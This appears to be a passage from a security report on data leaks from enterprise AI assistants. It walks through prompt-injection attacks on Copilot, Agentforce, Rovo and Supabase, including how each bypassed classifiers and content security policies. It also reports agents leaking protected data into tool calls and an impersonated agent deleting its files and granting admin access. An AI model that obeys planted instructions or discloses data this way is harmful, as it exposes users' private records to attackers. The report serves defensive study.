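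If each reply leaks at most b bits, the attacker needs at least H(S)/b replies to learn the whole secret. A random nine-digit project code contains about 30 bits, so yes-or-no answers could reveal it in about 30 questions. A company can limit the number of questions or lower b by making replies less informative, but lowering b alone only delays an attacker who has unlimited time.

In one case study, the attacker reconstructed a 500-word confidential report with 90% accuracy over 20 turns. In another, the attacker extracted a secret more than 99% of the time by asking about as many yes-or-no questions as the secret had bits. The second result follows almost directly if the assistant answers truthfully, because each answer can reveal one bit. A company needs to know how often its own assistant would answer such questions, and the simulation cannot establish that.

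Balashov and colleagues also tested several defences against typed questions and planted text:

- **Monitoring conversations.** A detector trained on synthetic conversations caught 90% of attacks when 10% of innocent conversations also set it off, and 75% when the false-alarm rate was 5%. A simpler rule based on keywords and repeated refusals caught 60% and 40%.
- **Checking the output.** A second model flagged 88% of the unauthorised text so that the system could remove it. Some cleverly worded replies passed a similar check.
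- **Restricting what the model reads.** When the assistant received only a description of a document, such as its length and topic, it could not leak the details. It also could not answer legitimate questions about them.
- **Training on past attacks.** Of 50 new attacks, 30 succeeded. After further training on those 30, the model resisted 25 of them, but new variants still got through.

The researchers report that the combined defences prevented complete extraction of the secret in more than 95% of attack conversations. That figure does not count partial leaks as failures, although they also write that learning only the name of a takeover target would be a major breach.

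The numbers warrant extra caution because the paper does not name the model tested or give the number of conversations, and it lacks the evaluation section promised in its introduction. The introduction also gives a detection rate of 96% at 5% false alarms, while the results give 75%. The paper demonstrates a plausible method and a useful way to measure leakage, but it does not show that Copilot leaks at these rates or that an employee with no plan would think of the right questions.

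### Why checking each message alone fails

A filter that reads one message at a time would not flag the question about German speakers. The message contains no confidential term, and each answer fits half of the 32 companies. A filter that blocked the question would also block many ordinary questions about staffing. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes such messages as harmful only in context. An attacker can spread them over time and across different tools, so no single tool receives enough of them to reveal the purpose.

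In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025), Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal tested whether models could recognise the danger for themselves. They divided harmless-looking records among several agents. One agent might hold the names that match customer numbers, another what each customer bought, and a third the conditions that appear in insurance claims. An attacker who combined their answers could infer that a named customer with no diagnosed heart condition was privately monitoring their heart.

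With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, two of the models blocked only 31% and 39% of the sensitive queries. When the agents also considered what the questioner might be trying to infer, the models blocked 89% to 97%. But success on legitimate tasks that needed the same kind of combination fell from 65–76% with simpler reasoning to 53–62%.

A third approach let the agents share their histories of questions and answers, and any one of them could veto a reply. They blocked 86% to 90% of sensitive queries and completed 66% to 70% of legitimate tasks. Access to what the questioner had already learned from the others seems to have helped the agents refuse more selectively. The researchers gave the attacker a correct plan in advance, so the leak rates are closer to a worst case than to what a curious employee would achieve.

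Monitors that read the whole conversation can also miss jailbreaks. One in *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) caught only 12.11% of successful jailbreaks and raised false alarms on 15.1% of clean conversations.

*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) proposes limiting how much an attacker can learn over a whole set of interactions. Unlike the measure Balashov and colleagues use, this limit counts only information that points towards answers the company wants to hide, so an employee who becomes certain of something harmless has not caused a breach. But to apply it, a company would have to decide in advance which conclusions are forbidden and estimate what the attacker already knows.

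### How simulated attackers learned to forge consent

A person who is refused can try another pretext, and software can do so thousands of times. In *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation*, Zhang and Yang (2025) used language models to search for pretexts that work. In each scenario, one agent gives private facts to a second agent, and a third agent, which has no right to those facts, tries to obtain them. The agents communicate through simulated applications such as email and messaging.

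Another model studied the conversations and rewrote the attacker's instructions to make them more effective. The researchers then held the attack constant and improved the defender's instructions in the same way. They repeated the cycle once, using five scenarios in which a plain request had leaked little. The main runs used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, as both attacker and defender.

The results below use a score called leak velocity. It is 100% if the defender reveals every sensitive item in its first action, lower if it reveals them later or reveals only some of them, and 0% if it reveals none.

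| Attacker's approach | Defender's instructions | Leak velocity |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | General advice to protect privacy | 3.4% |
| False urgency and claimed consent | General advice to protect privacy | 76.0% |
| False urgency and claimed consent | Obtain explicit confirmation from the person concerned | 2.5% |
| Impersonate that person, then cite the forged consent | Obtain explicit confirmation from the person concerned | 42.2% |
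| Impersonate that person, then cite the forged consent | Verify the sender at every step and contact the person directly | 7.1% |

The rule about confirmation stopped attackers who merely claimed to have consent, so attackers forged the consent instead. They sent a message in the other person's name, from their own account, and followed it with the request. Zhang and Yang think this would never fool a human, who would notice the wrong address. The final instructions required the defender first to ask the person concerned, then to wait, and to accept a reply only from that person's verified account. Further searching found no attack that worked better against these instructions.

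Impersonation also worked outside the simulation. Zhang and Yang tried it on GPT-5.1, which was operating a live Outlook account through a browser, and obtained a mental-health diagnosis in three of five attempts. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher changed their display name to that of an agent's owner. The agent detected the impersonation in the original channel, where it checked the user ID, but in a new private channel it accepted the name, deleted its own files and handed over administrative access.

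Zhang and Yang tested a defence that a language model wrote without going through the search. Its thorough-sounding instructions told the agent to verify identities and decline unauthorised requests. Leak velocity was 1.4% against plain requests but rose to 46.3% once the attackers had searched for a way round the defence. A company that tests its assistant with a fixed list of pretexts could therefore conclude that the assistant is safe when a persistent attacker would succeed.

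The stricter instructions initially cut the defender's share of helpful actions in harmless small talk from 93.4%, under the general advice, to 31.2%. Adding a sentence that told the defender to deal promptly with messages unrelated to sensitive information raised the share to 96.2% without increasing leaks. However, small talk is an easy test of helpfulness. The person concerned never gave real consent in these simulations, so refusing to share was always correct, and the study cannot show whether the defence would release data to someone who had permission.

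The defence's effectiveness also depended on the model. The stricter instructions cut GPT-4.1's failure rate against impersonation from 6.8% to zero, while the smaller gpt-oss-20B's rate stayed at about 12%. The attackers were agents writing to another agent, whereas an employee types to an assistant that may already be linked to a logged-in account. If it is, the surrounding software can check the account, so the model does not have to judge whether a name in a message is genuine.

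### Signs in the conversation logs

An administrator reading the logs would rarely find a message suspicious on its own. The detector that Balashov and colleagues built looks for unusual wording, a series of closely related questions, encoded text and phrases common in prompt injections. It also checks the replies for refusals and for passages from internal documents that the question did not call for. Each of these signs can also have an innocent explanation.

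| What the log shows | What an attacker may be doing | Who else does this |
|---|---|---|
| Related questions that each narrow the previous answer | Identifying a secret by elimination | An auditor tracing an error |
| A refusal, then the same request in new words or as a new task | Looking for a disguise that works | An entitled employee getting round a mistaken refusal |
| A role, deadline or permission that the user volunteers | Supplying a false reason to comply | A deputy covering for an absent manager |
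| A request for coded output or an odd choice of replies | Getting past an output filter | A programmer testing a data format |
| A reply that quotes a document the user never mentioned | Extracting text through an indirect question | Anyone whose search returned an extra passage |

Rephrasing after a refusal is an especially weak sign, because over-refusal is common and most people who meet it would try again.

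The problem is worse when attacks are rare. Suppose an assistant handles 10,000 conversations a week and ten of them are attacks. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the detector would flag seven or eight of the attacks along with about 500 innocent conversations. The administrator would have to read nearly 70 flagged conversations to find each attack. The false-alarm rate also comes from conversations that the researchers wrote or generated, and real employees are probably less predictable.

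An administrator can narrow the search by grouping logs by account rather than by conversation, since an attacker can ask two questions today and three next week. The administrator can also compare the questions with the person's work. An employee on the acquisition team has good reason to ask about German speakers, factories and euros in one afternoon. If a warehouse supervisor does the same, the administrator should work out what the answers reveal together, then ask the supervisor why they needed the information.

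## Instructions hidden in emails, links and documents

An employee who extracts a secret by asking questions leaves those questions in the logs, but when an outsider plants instructions in an email, the logs may show only an honest user's question. Suppose a stranger sends the account manager at the parts supplier a long email about delivery terms, and the account manager never opens it. Two days later, the account manager asks the assistant where the Harlow contract stands. The search returns the draft contract, the sales director's lowest price and a passage from the unread email. That passage contains instructions to put the most sensitive figure into an image's web address. The assistant adds the image to its answer, the account manager's browser requests it, and the lowest price appears in the stranger's server log.

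The theft depends on four steps:

1. Text from outside reaches a place that the assistant can read.
2. A user's ordinary request causes the assistant to read it.
3. The model treats the text as an instruction.
4. Data leaves through an exit channel.

The theft fails if any one of these steps fails. If the search skips mail from strangers, the passage never reaches the model. If the account manager asks only about public holidays, the search is unlikely to return the passage. If the model treats the passage only as information about deliveries, it will give a normal answer. And if nothing sends the figure to the stranger's server, only the account manager can see the assistant's odd answer.

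Each step is harder to block than this suggests, because the attacker can keep sending emails and needs only one to get through. Microsoft 365 Copilot is a well-documented example. Microsoft had put defences at several of these steps, but researchers repeatedly bypassed them in 2025 and 2026.

### EchoLeak: an email nobody opened

Aim Security's research team, Aim Labs, found the EchoLeak flaw in January 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). The team reported it to Microsoft and published the details that June, after Microsoft had fixed it. Ravia, who heads the team, explains the attack in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (2025).

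Getting an email into an employee's mailbox was easy, but Copilot also had to retrieve it. Many search systems represent each passage as an embedding, a list of numbers that captures roughly what the passage is about, and return the passages closest to the question. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a and b are the two lists, treated as arrows in space, and θ is the angle between them. A score near 1 means the arrows point in almost the same direction. An email about one subject has one position in this space, so only a few questions will be close to it.

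Ravia's team considered spreading copies of the email around the embedding space by changing characters at random. With one of OpenAI's embedding models, the similarity score between an altered text and the original could be as low as 0.7, which was lower than the score between greeting-card messages and the philosophy of science. The team expected that a language model would still understand the altered text. But they didn't know which embedding model Copilot used, so they chose the simpler method of writing one long email in sections. They presented each section as a guide to a common office subject, such as onboarding or leave, and repeated the instructions in each. Copilot then retrieved the email in response to questions on various topics.

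Microsoft used a classifier to catch planted instructions before they reached the model. The researchers got past it by addressing the instructions to the human recipient and never mentioning Copilot or AI. Employees might get many real emails that tell them to collect information and send it somewhere, so a filter that blocked all such wording would block a lot of legitimate work.

The researchers then had to get the data out. Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers, but it missed links written in a less common notation. Such a link could carry the data out if the victim clicked it. The same notation also worked for images, which a browser fetches without a click. The last safeguard was a content security policy, which lists the sites from which the browser may load material for a page. The attacker's server was not on the list, but several of Microsoft's own services were,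 and one belonging to Teams would fetch any address it received. The browser contacted Teams, and Teams contacted the attacker's server with the stolen data in the address.

An attacker could have obtained anything in the model's input this way, including the chat history and whatever Copilot had retrieved from mail and files. The planted instructions also got Copilot to leave the email out of its list of sources, on the pretext of compliance. Ravia calls the underlying fault a scope violation, because text from outside the organisation made the model use data from inside it. This is another confused deputy problem, in which an attacker without access to the data uses an email to exploit Copilot's access.

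Ravia writes that the attack did not rely on any specific behaviour by the victim, but the victim still had to ask Copilot a question close enough to one of the email's sections. Ravia gives no figure for how often that happened. As far as the team knew, company administrators had no setting that would have prevented the attack.

### SearchLeak: one click and two old web flaws

An attacker who persuades the victim to click a link does not have to wait for retrieval. Varonis, which sells data-security software, found a flaw in Copilot's enterprise search that allowed such an attack. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes three weaknesses that made the attack work.

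The first concerned the search term in a web address, which lets a link open a search page with the results already showing. Copilot passed this term to the model as a prompt, and the model would follow any instructions in it. Clicking an attacker's link therefore ran the attacker's instructions with the victim's access rights. The link led to a genuine Microsoft address, so link filters had no reason to block it.

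The other two weaknesses were types that web programmers have known about for years. Copilot was supposed to turn any web-page code in an answer into harmless text, but it did so only once the answer was complete. While the answer was still appearing, the browser processed the code and requested the image. This is a race condition, a flaw in which the result depends on which of two operations happens first. The content security policy should still have stopped the request from reaching the attacker, but its list of approved sites included Bing, whose image search would fetch a picture from any address it received. This is server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to make a request of the attacker's choosing.

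Taler points out that the attack needed all three. Without the injected search term, the attacker could not have put code in the answer. If Copilot had cleaned up the code in time, the browser would not have requested the image, and without Bing's help, the request could not have passed the data to the attacker. In the demonstration, the attack extracted the subject line of an email. Subject lines often contain one-time security codes, which an attacker can use to get into other accounts.

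Accounts differ on how severe SearchLeak was. According to Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026), Varonis called it critical, while Microsoft scored it 6.5 out of 10 (medium) because the victim had to click. The US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5 (high), judging that it needed no user action. Taler, however, attributes the "critical" rating to Microsoft.

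Both accounts can be right, because Microsoft publishes a severity label separately from the numerical score. STAR Labs' *M365 Copilot* (2026) records another Copilot flaw that Microsoft labelled critical despite a score of 5.3. TechRadar's *Microsoft 365 Copilot can be turned into a one-click data theft tool* reported that Microsoft had rated SearchLeak 10 out of 10, probably mistaking the label for a score. None of these ratings reflects what a particular company's Copilot can read, so they are a poor guide to how much that company stood to lose.

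### CoSnitch: instructions that stay in memory

Varonis found a related flaw in Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer assistant. Expert Insights' *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Chain Lets Hackers Steal Data* notes that the flaw does not appear to affect Microsoft 365 Copilot. It still matters to companies whose staff connect work accounts to Copilot Personal, which can read Gmail, Google Drive, OneDrive and calendars with the user's permission.

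Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes an undocumented setting in a link's address that made Copilot run a prompt without the user pressing Enter. Normally, a link could fill in Copilot's text box, but the user had to submit the prompt. The researchers learned about the setting from Copilot. They kept asking why a prompt could not run by itself, and in one of its explanations Copilot named the setting and described the protections that were supposed to have disabled it.

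The attack sent data out through Copilot's ability to fetch and summarise web pages, a feature that many assistants have. The injected prompt told Copilot to put stolen data in the address of a page and then summarise that page. In one test, Copilot retrieved an email containing a password from a connected Gmail account. Closing the browser tab did not stop the process. Varonis says the outgoing request looked like any other page request from Copilot, which would make the theft hard to spot from network traffic alone.

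A third weakness involved Copilot's memory, a store of notes about the user that Copilot adds to later conversations. When a user asked for a summary of a web page, instructions hidden in the page could make Copilot save a note of the attacker's choosing while the user saw a normal summary. The note was then part of every conversation until the user found the memory settings and deleted it. Changing the password or signing out of all sessions did not remove it.

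Varonis showed that such a note could make Copilot tell the user that a known software vulnerability posed no risk. Varonis says a note could also make Copilot forward data, although the memory examples it describes involve misleading answers. Deleting a malicious email normally stops the assistant from reading it again, but if the assistant has already copied the email's instructions into memory, someone has to delete them there too.

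### ReLeak: the same entry with three new exits

In December 2026, the team that found EchoLeak published three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. The team had become Cato AI Labs after the network-security company Cato Networks bought Aim Security. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents the attacks as three ways to turn an email into data theft. All three started the same way. The victim received an email and later asked Copilot an ordinary question, and Copilot retrieved the email and followed the instructions in it.

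*An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) describes how each attack got the data out. The first put the data in an image address, which passed through Bing to the attacker. In the second, Copilot saved a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing a link with the data in it, and Microsoft's servers followed the link when they processed the file in the background. The third used Copilot's code interpreter, which runs small programs for jobs such as calculations, to send the data directly to an outside server.

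The second attack is especially hard to catch by checking only what appears in the chat. *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (Antipov, 2026), citing Cato's findings, reports that in tests the data left between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if the employee never opened the file. The third attack bypassed a protection described in Microsoft's documentation, which says that the code interpreter runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no network traffic in or out. A company could reasonably have relied on that when deciding what to let Copilot read.

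The image attack resembled SearchLeak but used an email instead of a click. Microsoft had patched SearchLeak in June, and Cato reported its three attacks between 29 July and 20 August. The June patch evidently still let Copilot's answers send data out through Bing in some cases. Microsoft closed this route on 15 November, at least 87 days after Cato reported it.

Cato's researchers used AI agents to write test cases, study Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempt. Attackers can do the same, so a company should not assume that a flaw is safe just because finding it would take a lot of patient work.

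Other teams attacked Copilot through its ability to run code. Rubrik Zero Labs showed that a malicious document could make Copilot run code that escaped its sandbox and gave an attacker continuing control. PromptArmor found a sandbox escape in Copilot Cowork that could give an attacker access to a victim's emails and files. Microsoft mitigated it by 19 August 2026.

### Where data can leave

Even if a company blocks web links in the assistant's answers, an attacker can still extract data through any action that sends text generated by the model to an outside computer or writes it somewhere an outsider can read it.

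Some ways of extracting data are easy to overlook because they don't look like sending anything. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes a preview panel in Copilot that removed ordinary images from generated web pages but still loaded background images named in the page's styling. Microsoft labelled this flaw critical despite its score of 5.3. Choda (2026) describes how the security company Miggo planted instructions in a calendar invitation. When the victim asked Google's Gemini about their schedule, Gemini wrote a summary of their private meetings into a new calendar event, which the attacker could see in many company setups.

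| Exit channel | How the data reaches the attacker | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Link in an answer | The victim clicks an address that contains the data | First version of EchoLeak |
| Image in an answer | The browser requests the image automatically | EchoLeak, SearchLeak, ReLeak |
| Background image in a page preview | The preview requests it while displaying the page | Copilot's preview panel |
| Web page to summarise | The assistant requests an address that contains the data | CoSnitch |
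| Saved file | A server follows a link in the file during background processing | ReLeak |
| Program run by the assistant | The program contacts the attacker's server | ReLeak |
| Calendar event | The attacker opens an event that they can see | Gemini |
| Email or other message | The assistant sends it to an address the attacker supplied | Any agent that can send messages |
| Details passed to an outside service | The assistant includes protected data in a tool call | The marketing example below |

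EchoLeak, SearchLeak and the image version of ReLeak all sent data through Microsoft's own services. A list of approved sites therefore offers little protection if one of them will fetch any address on request, because the attacker can use that site to reach a server that is not on the list.

Researchers have found the same general attack chain outside Microsoft's and Google's products, including in Salesforce's agent software, where it was named ForcedLeak, and in Atlassian's assistant, Rovo. The details of how the data gets out are specific to each product, but most of the features in the table are common.

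### When planted text looks like a business requirement

In the Copilot attacks, the planted instructions added a task that the user had not requested. An attacker can also add a false requirement to a task that the user did request. Suppose an agent at the parts supplier is preparing an offer through an outside marketing service. It can see a customer's age, gender, income and occupation, but company policy forbids sending them to that service. A launch checklist in the shared files falsely lists all four as details the service needs for compliance. The agent prepares the right offer and sends it to the right service, but includes the four details.

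Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, tested this kind of attack. They divide it into four stages:

1. **Context assembly.** The agent receives a legitimate task along with data that it may read but may not use for that task.
2. **Authority conflict.** Text that an attacker has influenced presents the data as necessary, for example for an audit or an eligibility check.
3. **Argument generation.** The model fills in the tool call, including fields for the protected data.
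4. **Runtime disposition.** The software around the model blocks the call, removes the data, asks for confirmation or carries out the call.

The researchers define a violation as follows:

Violation = present(d) ∧ generated(d, f) ∧ ¬allow(s, d, p, r, f)

Here d is a piece of data, such as the customer's income, and f is a field in the tool call. The symbol ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". A violation occurs if the income was in the model's input, the model put it in the field, and the policy did not allow it. Whether the policy allows it depends on the data, the field, where the data came from (s), the purpose (p) and the destination (r). An ordinary permission check establishes only that the agent may read the income and may use the marketing service, not that it may send the income to that service.

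The experiment used invented customers and one task, drafting a product offer. Dong and co-authors tested six levels of pressure. The lowest provided empty fields for the four details and no memo, and the highest had a supposed compliance lead override the policy. They also tested four versions of the policy, from no visible rule to an explicit ban that took precedence over memos and claims of authority. Five models each attempted every combination once, for 24 sessions per model and 120 in all.

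In 60 of the 120 sessions, the model copied at least one protected detail into the tool call. The table shows the number of sessions with a leak. Each cell covers six sessions, except in the last column.

| Model | No visible rule | General advice to minimise data | Explicit ban | Ban that overrides memos | Total of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 15 (62.5%) |
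| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 11 (45.8%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 18 (75.0%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 11 (45.8%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 (20.8%) |

Across the models, the leak rate fell from 66.7% with no visible rule to 26.7% with the strictest one. All of the improvement came from the two DeepSeek models, which went from leaking in all 12 of their sessions to none. The three Claude models leaked in 8 of 18 sessions under both conditions.

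These figures are not a reliable way to rank the models. A single session changes a cell by almost 17 percentage points, and Haiku's total is low partly because of how the researchers counted sessions. In 10 of Haiku's 24 sessions they could not recover a usable tool call, and they counted those as sessions without a leak. Haiku leaked in 5 of the other 14.

The experiment also cannot show how much the false requirement increased leaks. In 20 of the 120 sessions there was no memo, only empty fields, but Dong and colleagues do not report leak rates for each level of pressure. Some models may fill in any field they see, which would be the ordinary over-disclosure that honest requests produce. The researchers captured each tool call before it could run, so the results measure what the models tried to send, and no data reached an outside service.

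Sessions with a leak exposed an average of 3.25 of the four profile details, so a model that broke the rule usually disclosed most of the profile. The models' explanations did not reliably reveal leaks. The DeepSeek models leaked in 26 sessions without once using the wording about exceptions that the researchers searched for, so a reviewer would have had to read the tool calls to find those leaks.

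Dong and colleagues also checked for a subtler leak, in which a model withholds the customer's income but uses it to choose which product tier to offer. They varied the income among $75,000, $175,000 and $275,000 across 60 sessions with the DeepSeek models, and the tier never changed. When the policy allowed the models to choose a tier by income, they did so correctly in all 30 sessions, which suggests the test could have detected such an influence.

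### Demonstrations, attempts and confirmed losses

Most evidence that these attacks work comes from researchers who attacked accounts they controlled. The table shows what is known about the Copilot cases. The CVE numbers refer to entries in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

| Attack | Finder | Entry | Exit | Patched | Known exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) | Aim Labs | Email | Link or image address | By 11 June 2025 | None known |
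| SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824) | Varonis | Link, with one click | Image address, through Bing | June 2026 | None mentioned by Taler |
| CoSnitch | Varonis | Link, with one click; web page for the memory flaw | Web page fetched for a summary | 18 August 2026 | None known |
| ReLeak, code (CVE-2026-78501) | Cato AI Labs | Email | Program run by Copilot | 17 September 2026 | None known |
| ReLeak, saved file (CVE-2026-124132) | Cato AI Labs | Email | Link in a saved file | 11 November 2026 | None known |
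| ReLeak, image (CVE-2026-124115) | Cato AI Labs | Email | Image address, through Bing | 15 November 2026 | None known |

The finders sell security products and would probably gain from announcing a real attack, so they have little reason to hide one. But they see little of what happens in other companies, and they might not detect a theft that looks like normal Copilot traffic. Microsoft is better placed to know because it runs the service. Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed EchoLeak affected no customers. This is stronger evidence than a researcher's statement that they know of no victims, although Ravia does not say how Microsoft checked.

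Press coverage often blurs the difference between a demonstration and an attack. The headline of Fadilpašić (2026), *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, calls ReLeak a "campaign" that "looks to steal data from victims", though it was the work of Cato's researchers. Incident databases can make the same mistake. OECD's *Google GeminiJack AI Vulnerability Exposes Corporate Data* (2025), an AI-generated entry, classes a flaw in Google's Gemini Enterprise as an incident that directly caused harm, on the grounds that it enabled attackers to steal data. But the same entry reports that researchers at Noma Labs disclosed the flaw and Google patched it. A company that estimated its risk by counting such entries would include researchers' findings in its count of thefts.

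There is better evidence that criminals are trying. *Fooling AI Agents*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported instructions planted on live web pages. One Unit 42 example, cited in Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, was a scam page with hidden text meant to make an AI system approve its advertisements. That was a real attempt at prompt injection, but it was meant to get past a reviewer rather than to extract company data.

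Proofpoint, which sells email security, also found tools for indirect prompt injection on sale in closed criminal forums in 2026. Subscriptions started at about $150 a month. The tools generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages with instructions hidden in them, for example in white text on a white background. One sample was a calendar invitation with instructions for an assistant to upload financial data and then delete the evidence. The invitation appeared in the recipient's calendar before they had accepted it.

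These tools show intent and would make attempts cheap, but they do not show that anyone has used them successfully. Proofpoint calls the techniques experimental and doubts that an assistant would process the hidden text in one of the PDFs. It says most reporting on prompt injection still comes from research and speculation, and suggests that criminals have had little reason to change methods while deceiving people works so well.

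None of these accounts identifies a company that lost data to planted instructions, and the number of such losses is unknown. The published Copilot attacks should no longer work, because Microsoft fixed the flaws on its own servers and customers had nothing to install. A company that has built its own assistant doesn't get these fixes and may have to find similar flaws itself before an attacker does.

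## Cases from customer support, human resources and finance

The email attacks on Copilot began with a message from a stranger. A company could keep strangers' mail out of its assistant's searches, though this would be inconvenient. It can't do the same for a customer support agent, which has to read what strangers write. Human resources and finance departments also receive text from outsiders, but their data can leak in another way, when someone combines figures that each look harmless.

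As with Copilot, most of the published cases are demonstrations on live products by firms that sell protection against such attacks. One other case was a real incident that exposed job applicants' records, and another was a laboratory test in a simulated bank.

### ForcedLeak: instructions in a sales form

An AI agent in customer support or sales can typically read names, addresses, orders, past complaints and notes about potential customers. Outsiders write much of this material through tickets and web forms, where attackers can hide instructions to the agent. An agent may also disclose some of the data with no attacker involved, as when one told a customer seeking a refund about the company's watchlist flag.

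Noma Security, which sells security for AI agents, demonstrated this in 2025 on Salesforce's Agentforce, a live product that companies use to build agents that work on their customer records. Noma's report, which Nytro (2025) reposted as *ForcedLeak* on a security forum, describes an attack through Web-to-Lead, a feature that puts a contact form on a company's website or trade-show stand. Whatever a visitor types becomes a lead, a record of a potential customer.

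The name and company fields accept 40 or 80 characters, but the description field accepts 42,000, so the researchers put their instructions there. The text stayed in the customer records until an employee asked Agentforce to check the lead and reply to the person's questions. The agent answered some harmless questions in the text, but it also followed an instruction to look up the email addresses of the company's leads and put them in the web address of an image.

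Like Microsoft, Salesforce let the browser load images only from approved domains, but one of these had expired. The researchers bought it for $5, and the browser sent them the email addresses. The Copilot attacks instead used an approved site that passed the data on to the attacker.

Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025, and The Hacker News (2025) gives its severity as 9.4 out of 10. Salesforce regained control of the domain and stopped agents from sending output to untrusted sites, according to SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft*. Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, reports that Salesforce began enforcing this rule on 8 September. In *ForcedLeak*, Willison (2025) explains that Salesforce first corrected the browser's list of trusted domains and then added a separate check on the links an agent can generate. The second measure is more useful because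 it doesn't leave everything to the browser, though it still depends on somebody noticing when a trusted domain lapses.

That August, Salesforce's *Security Advisories* also announced that Agentforce would need a person's confirmation before taking standard service actions, such as resetting a password, updating a contact or commenting on a case. Confirming comments protects confidentiality as well as accuracy, because customers can often read the comments on their own cases. The requirement would not have stopped ForcedLeak, because the data left when the employee's browser displayed the answer, without the agent changing any record for a person to approve.

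### Rovo: a switch that left the exit open

PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* (2026) demonstrates an attack on another live product, Atlassian's assistant Rovo. Rovo works across Jira, where teams track tickets, and Confluence, where they keep documents. In the demonstration, a user uploads a file that looks like a guide to managing a backlog and asks Rovo to organise their Jira tickets. Rovo searches Jira and Confluence, which the task plausibly requires. Following instructions hidden in the file, it then adds what it found to the end of an attacker's web address and opens the address itself, so the attack does not need the browser. The attacker can then read the tickets and documents in the server's log. The user gets sensible suggestions about the backlog and no sign that anything else happened.

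In this test, the hidden text came from an uploaded file, but PromptArmor says the source does not matter and lists external support tickets as another possibility.

PromptArmor found that the attack still worked after an administrator turned off Rovo's web search for the whole organisation, because the setting removed the search but left the tool that opens web pages. Nothing checked whether Rovo had composed the page's address itself. A company that relies on such a setting should test it by asking the assistant to open a page on a server the company controls, then checking that server's log for the request.

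The Hacker News (2026) disputes PromptArmor's description of the attack as zero-click, because the victim has to give Rovo the poisoned content and then ask for something. The narrower claim is that Rovo sent the data without asking for anyone's approval. PromptArmor reported the flaw to Atlassian on 23 May 2026, received only an acknowledgement, and published on 5 August. The Hacker News could not confirm a fix as of 8 August.

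Varonis found another way to attack Rovo that summer, also in the live product. A link could carry a prompt that Rovo ran as soon as a signed-in user clicked it, much like the SearchLeak attack on Copilot. In a demonstration, Varonis used this to extract a private API key from Confluence. Atlassian fixed the flaw, called RovoBlast, on 8 July, but it is unclear from the disclosures whether the fix also affected PromptArmor's attack. Neither firm reported evidence that anyone had used its attack against a real company.

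In both attacks, the thief could reach only what the victim could read, but that may still be a great deal. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* reports that when the researchers asked Rovo what it had access to, its answer listed Slack, Microsoft 365, Google Workspace and relational databases as well as Atlassian's own products. Atlassian offers connectors to more than 50 platforms. A support team that installs an assistant to sort tickets may also have connected those tickets to everyone's mail.

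Administrators can block Rovo for particular apps, and some can restrict it to particular groups of users. But according to The Hacker News, if a site runs several apps in the Jira family, Rovo's chat and search stay available until the administrator has blocked Rovo for all of them.

### When the ticket is also the way out

An attacker who can read their own support ticket can use it to receive stolen data, without needing a web address. Willison's *Cato CTRL™ Threat Research* summarises a 2025 demonstration by Cato Networks against Atlassian's server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting language models to tools and data. An outsider files a ticket containing instructions, and an employee asks an AI tool to handle the ticket. The tool follows the instructions with the employee's access rights and writes internal data into the ticket, where the outsider reads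 it.

In 2025, the firm General Analysis demonstrated the same pattern with Supabase, a company that provides databases for app developers, using a live product and a database set up for the purpose. In the demonstration, a developer asks Cursor, a programming assistant, to list the latest support tickets. Cursor reads them through an MCP connection to the database. One ticket contains instructions to fetch private data and add it to the ticket's conversation, where the person who filed the ticket can see it.

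Supabase databases can have row-level security, a set of rules that determine which rows each user may read. General Analysis, quoted in Willison (2025), says Cursor was using an account called the service role, which bypasses all of those rules. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) disputes that description, saying that MCP does not bypass row-level security and that the rules remain fully enforced, but it concedes that the connection had higher privileges in this case. Both accounts agree that the rules were working but did not apply to the assistant.

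Supabase had tried to prevent such attacks by wrapping database query results in warnings against following any commands they contained. It tested the warnings on weaker models that were easier to fool, and also experimented with classifiers. Supabase says these measures reduced the risk without eliminating it, and now advises developers never to connect an agent directly to production data, the live records of real customers. It knew of no customer that had suffered a leak through MCP.

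It also recommends that a person approve every tool call, but warns that people tire of this. The warning seems fair, because the developer in General Analysis's scenario had asked for a list of tickets and would have had to read a database command closely to notice that it accessed something other than tickets.

Three common restrictions would have had quite different effects on these attacks:

| Restriction | ForcedLeak | Rovo, through a file | Supabase |
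|---|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot change records | No effect, because displaying the answer sent the data | No effect, because opening a web page sent the data | Closes the exit used, since the agent could not write to the ticket |
| Output can go only to sites the company still controls | Stops it | Stops it, if the rule covers the tool that opens pages | No effect, because the data never left the database |
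| The agent can read only what the task needs | Stops it, since one lead's questions do not require the others' addresses | Reduces the loss, since sorting tickets still requires many tickets | Stops it, since listing tickets does not require other tables |

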